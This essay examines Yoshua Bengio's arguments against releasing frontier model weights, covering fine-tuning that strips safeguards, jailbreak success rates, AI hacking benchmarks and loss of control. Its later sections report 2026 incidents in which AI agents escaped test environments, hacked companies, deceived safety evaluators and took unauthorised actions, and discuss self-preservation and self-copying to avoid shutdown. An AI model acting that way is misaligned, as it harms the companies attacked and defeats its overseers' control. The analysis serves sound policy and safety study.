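# Yoshua Bengio's objections to releasing frontier model weights

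## Who Bengio is and which releases Bengio objects to

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for helping to develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec. In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

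Since 2023, Bengio has argued that a company should not be free to decide on its own to put its most capable AI models online for anyone to download. He argues that nobody can take such a model back, that some of the people who download it will use it to do harm, and that its free circulation makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Whether he objects to a particular release depends on what the company makes available and how capable the model is.

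### Weights, open weights and open source

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does well at its task, which for a language model is initially predicting text. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download. If a model is closed, the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and users send requests and receive answers.

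The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Within about ten days of the unveiling, Moonshot published the model's weights, which total 2.8 trillion parameters according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Other organisations could then host K3 on their own machines and modify it as they liked.

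Journalists often call such a model "open source", and so does Bengio. Strictly, an open-source release includes everything other people need to study, change and share it, which for an AI model includes a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the description of the training data that the definition requires. Some releases are more complete. A Swiss public consortium, for example, has published the weights, data and training code of a national model. The distinction matters little for Bengio's argument, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and change what it does.

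The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Bengio told US senators in 2023 that training a large model from scratch cost something like a hundred million dollars, while somebody who already had the weights could very cheaply "tune" them for a particular job, such as imitating an internet troll.

### The statements of 2023

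That explanation comes from a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, for which Bengio also submitted the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). In it he listed four things that governments could act on to prevent major harm: who has access to powerful AI, whether its goals match what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. On access, he compared powerful AI to passenger jets, which very few people may fly, and only after someone has checked their skill and trustworthiness. His detailed suggestions include licensing anyone with access to the source code or weights of advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency".

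He did not give a figure for the threshold or spell out what the proposal would mean for open weights. A developer cannot publish a model for download and also confine it to licence holders, so the proposal amounts to a ban on open release for models above the threshold, while models below it could still be released openly.

Bengio's spoken remarks that afternoon sound more sweeping. According to the transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was chairing, asked the witnesses about immediate threats to the 2024 election. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, talked about watermarks that would identify AI-made content. Bengio replied that watermarks would not catch people who ran open models themselves and ignored the law, and that such people could cheaply tune a published model for trolling or deepfakes.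 He added that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited fixes anyway, Bengio said that "one immediate fix is to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models." He said governments could bring that about because very few companies were able to make such models.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal raised the topic of open source, mentioning LLaMA, the model family that Meta had released, and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that people had adapted to make non-consensual sexual material. Bengio was more careful here and did not repeat the call to stop releasing large models. He said the dangerous cases were "a tiny minority of all the code that's open source". He had been "a staunch advocate of open source" for his whole scientific career and thought it was great for scientific progress. He asked for a government definition of a dangerous system,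 updated as the technology changed, and for careful evaluation of future models against it before release.

Bengio's concern also extended beyond weights to some of the methods for producing them, including code published by universities. Academics could seldom afford to train very large models, but a rich bad actor could use their code to do so. He therefore wanted ethics boards to review AI research as they review biology and medicine.

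In December, Bengio wrote in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a Senate forum on catastrophic risks from AI, that "a regulator and not the CEO of a company" should decide whether a developer may open-source a powerful frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. He wanted a regulator to balance the pros and cons of open source, which means it could still allow some releases. He also argued that regulators could be fairly confident in applying looser rules to models trained with little computing power, because the most capable models had so far needed very large amounts of it. The cut-off would have to change as training became more efficient.

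### The concession of 2024 and the "immediate fix"

The fullest treatment is Bengio's July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written after a year of public debates, many of them with LeCun. One part answers people who see open-source code and weights as the solution to the dangers of AI at or above human level. Bengio first concedes that publishing AI systems "may plausibly currently be more beneficial than detrimental to safety", because it allowed academics to do safety research on them and because the systems of the day were apparently not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, whether through bad actors or loss of control.

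Bengio's comparison, which he hedges twice, concerns only safety, not the usefulness of open models to business or to science at large. It holds only as long as the second reason does, because the benefit to academic research would hardly outweigh a catastrophe. Bengio went on to ask whether company heads or elected governments should draw the line once capabilities had grown, and thought the answer obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. He called it a painful question whether sharing knowledge freely is always good, and compared the weights of a human-level AI to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

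This appears to conflict with what Bengio told Blumenthal in July 2023, when he wanted companies to stop releasing large pretrained models. A year later, with stronger models in circulation, he thought that releases up to then had perhaps done more good than harm. Had Congress taken his 2023 advice, academics would have lost some of the models whose usefulness he later cited.

Part of the gap between the two statements arises because Bengio was answering Blumenthal's question about elections, whereas the concession is about catastrophic risk. A model far too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon can still produce propaganda in large quantities, so the 2023 releases could be a problem for an election without posing a catastrophic danger. On this reading, the statements concern different harms and can both be true.

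That does not fully resolve the problem, because the 2023 remark contains no threshold or test, while everything else Bengio put forward that year contains one or the other. His licensing proposal for the same hearing set a threshold of competency, and in the closing exchange he proposed evaluation before release. Amodei, who spoke next, said that he strongly shared Bengio's view, but that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks and he was worried about where things were heading. Bengio spoke again afterwards and did not dispute this. Most likely, the "immediate fix" was an improvised answer to a senator pressing for fixes, and was broader than the view Bengio held then or has defended since. The remark is weak evidence that he opposes open weights as such, but it does show that he was ready to restrict them over harms well short of catastrophe, and he does not retract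 that in the 2024 essay.

### Statements since 2025

Bengio has since worked on making open release safer as well as arguing for limits on it. In September 2025 he co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with Casper, O'Brien and 19 others. According to the summary on the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio*, open-weight models have advantages of their own as well as risks, and there are 16 unsolved technical problems in managing them, from training data to monitoring after release. Bengio would have little reason to work on these problems if he thought all such releases indefensible. In December 2025, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, he sorted the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Open weights add to the first risk by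 giving weak actors more capability, but keeping every powerful model closed adds to the second by strengthening the few companies that own them.

By April 2026, Bengio's tone on current models had sharpened. Anthropic had just built Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, and had given access only to a small group of firms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports Bengio's warning that openly released models, which are progressing rapidly in China, could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos because users can remove the safeguards that keep a model from giving harmful help. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind the American ones. In the same interview, he credited open systems with transparency and democratic benefits. He also objected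 to Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, which suggests that he doesn't simply prefer closed models. It made no sense to him that "private individuals" should decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure.

Bengio's 2024 concession looks weaker after this. It rested on open models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and he was now describing how serious hacking ability could reach anyone who can download a model. If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, he estimates that this would take roughly six months.

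Bengio's statements from the second half of 2026 have mostly concerned AI agents rather than open weights. In a post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributed recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks to the way companies train their models. In an interview that The Korea Times carried the same month, he named autonomous agents as the central threat and called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Neither suggests that he has changed his mind about open weights, and the April interview appears to be his latest direct statement on them. It came three months before Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model that GZERO Media describes as reportedly matching, and in some cases beating, the most advanced American systems. Bengio has never put a number on his threshold, so if he judged K3, it would be clearer where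 the threshold lies than it is from his general statements.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to manage them. The countries that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley commissioned the series. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the second is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For the second edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts led by Bengio had full discretion over the content.

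The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair. The distinction matters because the Report contains no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* noted at the launch of the 2026 edition, whereas Bengio's claim that a regulator should rule on open release is a policy recommendation. Someone can accept every finding in the Report about open-weight models and still reject that claim. Bengio kept the two roles separate in the same interview, speaking as a researcher rather than as chair when he discussed the prospects for an international agreement. In his 2024 essay, he repeatedly cites the Report for evidence and, on loss of control, also for the range of expert disagreement.

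## Why a release cannot be undone and how it helps misuse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files and post them on other sites. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer can take down the original page, but it has no list of the copies and no way to delete them.

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Amodei, rather than Bengio, gave the fullest account of what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he explained that a company running its own model can watch how people use it, and can cut off anyone who misuses it or change what the model will do. A company that has released the model openly can do none of this. Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so he had a commercial reason to stress the point, but few people would dispute the facts. Some users even prefer a model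 that no company can monitor or switch off.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio made the narrower point that an open model "cannot be fixed against newly discovered vulnerabilities". A vulnerability here is a way to get harmful help that the model's developer meant to block. If the developer of a closed model learns of one, it can correct the model for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but most of those who switch to it will be people who never meant any harm, and anyone who wants the flawed version can keep using it.

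The *International AI Safety Report* supports this part of Bengio's case. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, found that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model or ensure they all receive safety updates. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The 2025 edition also credits open release with helping outside researchers find flaws.

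Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more serious, because a developer that holds weights back can still publish them later but can't recall them once they are out. It doesn't show that a release will do harm, since copies of many old models are still in circulation and nobody worries about them. The risk of a mistake is also larger than tests on release day suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power per answer. Other people can apply such techniques to published weights, so a model that was safe enough at release may be more capable months later, even if its developer has done nothing to it.

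### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that check requests and staff who look for suspicious accounts. These work only on the developer's own service, so a person who runs a private copy can avoid them. The other main safeguard, the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, is part of the released weights, but fine-tuning can remove it.

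In his written statement of December 2023, Bengio told senators that researchers had removed the protections of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer, for a few hundred dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a research review, supports his figure. It cites a team that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. Bengio had put the cost of training a large model at roughly $100 million, about 500,000 times as much. Other researchers cited in the review found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a user may damage them by accident.

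Llama 2 is very weak by today's standards, and these results provide little evidence of how much harm anyone could have done with it. But they show that a developer cannot rely on trained refusals once the weights are public. Such fine-tuning also happens outside laboratories. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to do harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

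Bengio concedes in the essay that fine-tuning takes technical expertise. But only one person needs that expertise, because that person can post the altered model for everyone else to download.

A model without safeguards is most concerning if it can supply skills that its user lacks. Amodei told the senators in 2023 that some steps in producing a biological weapon required knowledge not available on Google or in textbooks, and that AI might let many more people misuse biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, someone could remove those safeguards.

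Fine-tuning can also add a harmful ability. Bengio cites a study from the Swiss university EPFL in which GPT-4, a closed model from 2023, persuaded people better than humans did when it had personal information about them. He asks what would happen if somebody trained such a system further on millions of conversations, purely to make it better at changing minds. Bengio cites no example of this, so it is conjecture. But a developer can refuse to carry out such training on a model it hosts, whereas it cannot stop others from doing so once the weights are published.

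### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

This argument would be much weaker if developers could make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such "tamper resistance" as a key goal for open-weight models. The most encouraging result so far comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose lead researchers, O'Brien and Casper, also worked with Bengio on the list of open technical problems.

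The researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning, so that fine-tuning would have nothing to uncover. They built an automatic filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat-related text, the models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

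The researchers themselves found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Their models were also only about a four-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about pathogens is a fairly separate subject, and a general-purpose model can do without most of it, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably end up with a model that could not write or repair software, which is one of the main things customers want. Filtering, the best current safeguard for open weights, may therefore do a lot against biological misuse and very little against cyberattacks. The November 2025 update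 to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes filtering as more robust than other methods but calls technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

Until that changes, a developer has to assume that some users will alter the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, which a test of the model as shipped would miss.

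### Nuclear bombs and virus genomes

Bengio has quoted Hinton's comparison of open weights to nuclear bombs, which comes up often in this debate. It conveys that some technologies are too dangerous for general sale, but it fits open weights poorly. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and guarded by governments, whereas anyone can copy weights for almost nothing. In that respect, weights are harder to contain than bombs. But models also have everyday uses, which bombs do not, and a model that helps an attacker break into a computer network can also help the network's owner fix the vulnerability.

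Bengio compares releasing weights to publishing the DNA sequence of a dangerous virus, and the comparison relies on readers agreeing that nobody should publish one. But scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, anybody can look it up, and no outbreak has followed. Turning a sequence into a virus takes a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, and some companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The example suggests that publishing dangerous information can be tolerable if the steps needed to use it are hard enough.

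But those steps have become easier. By 2017, a Canadian team had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments. The scientists who published the smallpox genome made their decision under the conditions of the 1990s, and no one could reverse it when those conditions changed. Bengio has a similar worry about weights. An AI model may also provide some of the skill that a genome sequence alone does not, by answering questions and correcting mistakes. The smallpox reply therefore refutes the simple claim that nobody should ever publish dangerous information, but it is a weaker objection to Bengio's claim, which concerned AI systems at or above human level.

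### Jailbreaks, hardware and marginal risk

A common objection is that people misuse closed models too. They jailbreak them by phrasing requests in ways that get around the trained refusals. Researchers have even removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Bengio accepts that closed systems can be abused, but replies that attacks on open systems are much easier to find and that only the developer of a closed system can fix the flaw afterwards.

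Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse, but it helps a developer respond. Anthropic keeps its weights private, yet its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The company detected and disrupted these operations, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that could help with cyberattacks. However, a company can only count the misuse it detects, and shutting an account does not repair damage already done. Closed models therefore have only a partial advantage, which they would lose if somebody stole the weights.

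Another objection is that few people could run the largest models even if they had the weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued this in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which he wrote for Interconnects in April 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos. He guessed that a model on that scale might have eight trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. He argued that the best attackers would get better tools, but that an open release "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". Bengio had written in 2024 that using or fine-tuning human-level systems would be cheap and would not require high-end chips, but for the largest models Lambert's estimate looks more accurate.

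Still, a government or an established criminal gang could easily pay $10,000 a day for as long as an attack takes. The cost reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't exclude the most capable ones. It also protects less each year as chips improve, while the published weights remain available.

Lambert also recalls similar warnings in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2, and in 2023 over GPT-4. Both alarms faded. That is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions, but he still thinks that hacking may turn out to be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model is morally grey, and that image generators have already crossed one by enabling non-consensual deepfakes.

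The most important objection concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker can get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one more model achieves little. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found broad agreement among experts that openness should be assessed by its marginal risk, and noted that a release can also lower a risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved.

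The test has a weakness when people apply it to one release at a time, because small increases in risk can add up, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 edition. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and that a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. If ten developers then publish models one after another, and each model adds 0.3 points, every release passes and the yearly risk rises to 1 + (10 × 0.3) = 4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack within a decade is about a third, compared with about 10% at the original rate.

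The rule fails because it compares each model with a world that already contains the previous ones. The regulator could instead apply the 0.5-point limit to the total increase since the beginning, approving the first model and rejecting the second, which would bring the total to 0.6.

The risks from real releases may not add up so neatly. If ten models offer much the same help, the first may account for most of the increase. The example also assumes that somebody can measure a difference of 0.3 points, which nobody can do at present. It shows that a regulator could approve every release correctly by its own rule and still end up with a level of risk that it would never have accepted in one step, but it is not evidence that open releases have quadrupled any risk.

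### Hacking and the release of GLM-5.3

Cyberattacks are now the best test of Bengio's argument, because AI systems already have the relevant abilities and researchers can measure them. These abilities prompted Bengio's April 2026 warning about open models. In the same interview with Nolan, he also saw a danger to ordinary open-source software. Its public code has long helped volunteers find and fix mistakes, but AI systems can now search that code for weaknesses much faster than people can.

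Three months later, in July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, according to CAISI, the American institute. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, on any of the 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average, and takes the result as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat.

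Within weeks, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws. Baptista and Chen reported the company's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's restricted model, but slightly beat Mythos 5 on a test of finding and confirming flaws. Z.ai recognised the danger, so it delayed releasing the weights and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It later published the weights.

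Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in Anthropic's 29 September report, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Overall, Anthropic judged that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people.

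Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, and a free rival of similar quality threatens that business. In July, Lawfare quoted a source who said that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration every few months to ban open-weight models. But others have confirmed much of the finding about capability. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security firm Irregular reached a similar view in October. In Irregular's tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

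The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, since it rests on Anthropic's tests of its own model against a competitor's. It also matters less than it seems to, because even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request in those tests, a determined attacker could still have fine-tuned the refusals away. Weak safeguards mainly help casual attackers, who wouldn't bother to remove stronger ones.

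Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Whether they gain as much as attackers depends partly on timing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. That head start lasted about five months, close to the six months Bengio estimated in April. An open release gives defenders no further lead, and after they find a flaw, someone still has to write the repair and every affected organisation has to install it.

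So far there is little sign of the harm Anthropic feared. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against the most alarming predictions, since a wave of major attacks would have been hard to miss whatever tools the attackers used. It is weaker evidence about smaller attacks, because victims can seldom tell which model an intruder ran, and Z.ai has no record when an intruder runs a private copy.

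## How open weights could make loss of control more likely

Besides people using a model to do harm, Bengio fears loss of control, in which an AI system acts against what people intend and nobody can stop or correct it. The system would have to be capable enough to evade control by the people in charge of it and have a reason to resist being switched off.

An AI could escape human control simply because someone told it to. In his December 2023 statement, Bengio noted that some AI researchers have said publicly that they want super-capable AIs to replace humanity. Someone with that view could instruct a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio thinks giving such an instruction should be a crime.

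The other reason applies even if nobody wants such a thing. A system can't finish its task if people switch it off, so staying in operation is a useful step towards almost any goal. Researchers call such a step an instrumental goal. In his September 2026 essay, Bengio suggests that training may reinforce this one. A model first learns to imitate human writing, in which self-preservation is a constant theme, and then learns by trial and error to act in whatever way completes its tasks. He says he uses "seeks" to describe how a system behaves, without claiming that it is conscious.

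Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Bengio cites in his 2024 essay, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. A closed model could acquire a survival goal just as easily as an open one, so his case against releasing weights depends on what risk publication adds.

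### What publishing the weights adds

Only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Bengio told senators that public access to a very advanced model would make it much easier and cheaper to develop an uncontrollable AI, including by accident. Anyone able to fine-tune the published model could deliberately give it a survival goal. They could also train it to finish long tasks by any means, without noticing that they were rewarding it for getting round supervision. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's safeguards. The accidental case may well be more important, because far more people want an AI agent that gets things done than would welcome the end of humanity.

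Nobody has a list of the copies after an open release, so governments could not track them. "Governments know where uranium is," Bengio wrote in the same statement, and argued that they must also know where the most advanced models are and whether anyone is using them in ways that could create uncontrollable AI.

Governments track processed uranium rather than ore in the ground, but the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows why weights are harder to track. If somebody takes uranium from a store, the store holds less than its records show, and an inspector can notice. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors therefore couldn't reconstruct a list of holders after a release, so a government that wants one has to start it while few organisations have the weights and keep the model from being published. Even then the list could be wrong, because a thief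 could copy a closed model's weights without anything going missing.

Limits on computing power would also become somewhat less effective. Very few companies make the advanced chips needed to train frontier models, which gives governments a way to control training. The 2024 essay discusses chips that would run only code approved by an authority agreed on by the countries involved. But such controls apply to training, the expensive part of the work, which the developer of a published model has already done. The controls would keep some value if, as Lambert estimated, the largest models need about 100 advanced chips to run, but 100 chips are much easier to hide than a large data centre.

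Finally, Bengio wanted frontier systems to have a secure off-switch that a regulator could trigger. He was not reassured by the common argument that a developer could simply unplug its AI, because the developer might not want to if the system was profitable or if the developer had itself told it to do something dangerous. A regulator could require a switch in the data centres of a developer and its partners, but it would have no effect on a private copy elsewhere. If the switch were part of the published software, whoever held the copy could delete it.

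Bengio warns that an AI system could also avoid a shutdown on its own, by copying itself around the world like a computer worm. In that case, developers would be unable to shut down even a closed model.

Bengio also describes a slower way of losing control, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so. Open weights make little difference here, since a subscription to a closed model would serve those organisations just as well.

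### A million holders

Wide access can be dangerous even if almost everyone is careful. Suppose a million people hold the weights of a very capable model, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance that nobody causes one is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. With ten holders, it would be about 0.001%.

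Copies of the same model would not fail entirely independently, because they would share any hidden flaw. In the extreme case, either every copy fails or none does. The chance of any disaster is then only one in a million, but all million copies would fail together. Real copies would fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, because they share flaws but their owners alter them and use them differently.

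The example also treats all holders as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 999,990 of them pose no risk and the other ten each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then about 65%, almost the same as before, but reducing the number of downloads would achieve little unless it kept out those ten people. A company that hosts a closed model can at least try to identify them, whereas anyone can use a public download page.

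Nobody knows the real risk per person, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If it were one in a billion, a million holders would produce a total risk of only 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that careful holders cannot stop careless ones, which many supporters of open release dispute.

### Good AIs against bad AIs

In his 2024 essay, Bengio disputes the argument that if everyone had a human-level AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people than bad. He says a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI, since nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its owner intends. He adds that a minority of rogue AIs might still win if they could choose a form of attack that is hard to defend against.

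His first answer weakens the idea that good owners will protect everyone else, but it applies equally to closed models, because a well-meaning company can't guarantee a well-behaved AI any more than a well-meaning individual can. The answer is therefore a reason to prefer a few companies to a million individuals only because a few are easier to supervise.

The second answer concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio's main example is biological weapons. An attacker can develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and it then spreads exponentially while defenders look for a cure. He argues that human armies have seldom used such weapons mainly because a pathogen can infect the attacker's own side and may mutate so that any cure they have prepared no longer works. An AI system trying to eliminate humanity would not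 be deterred by this risk.

This is the better answer, because having more defenders doesn't necessarily make a defence faster. A million AI systems might design a vaccine within a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast. But a rogue AI would face physical limits too, since it would need people or robots to make the pathogen. Defenders can also prepare by storing protective equipment and screening orders for DNA. They are even better placed in software, because they can search their own code before an attacker does and send the same repair to every user.

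Bengio has proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories that would build defensive AI, so his disagreement with this argument is largely about who should hold such systems.

### The head start of closed models

The strongest counter-argument is about timing rather than the number of good people. So far, closed models have generally reached each new level of ability first. By the time anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, developers and governments have had some months to study and prepare for it, and they have stronger AI to help them. Someone can accept that a release is irreversible and that nobody can track the copies, and still think it tolerable if the open model is far enough behind the closed ones.

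How far behind open models are depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. He took the best open-weight model and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open model appeared. Other major open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release, and the figures show no steady trend since 2024.

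The gap is wider in hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, Mozilla measured the length of the tasks models can complete and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, although Raschka's figures show little sign of this so far.

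None of these figures measures how well a model could escape human control. The hacking figure is probably the most relevant, because a system that spread by itself would have to break into other computers. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead may be longer than any of these figures. But that extra time helps other defenders only if the companies share what they have learned.

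Three to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but much less time than it took to produce a Covid-19 vaccine. Even in software, a repair doesn't protect people until they install it. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. It found the flaws by working backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users.

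Lambert, who had been sceptical of the alarm in April, returned to the subject on 30 October after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He cited a report that emergency responders were under strain, but thought that this "seems like the system working", since more people were now trying to repair the internet's software. If he is right, the head start has been useful despite the strain.

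### The agent incidents of 2026

A head start also depends on companies noticing problems in their own models. In September 2026, Bengio discussed incidents in which AI agents escaped to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in TIME that month, Bengio (2026) called recent incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI.

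The best-documented incidents involved closed models. In July, agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the most severe incident that OpenAI has identified from its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that the company had kept for internal use. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. In August, a British safety evaluation found that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

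Keeping weights private is therefore not enough to keep an AI system under control. OpenAI had the staff, records and off-switch that Bengio wants for frontier models, though OpenAI, not a regulator, controlled the switch. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the company still missed several signs, weeks before the July attack, that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The incidents, in which the owners were companies, also support Bengio's point that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI.

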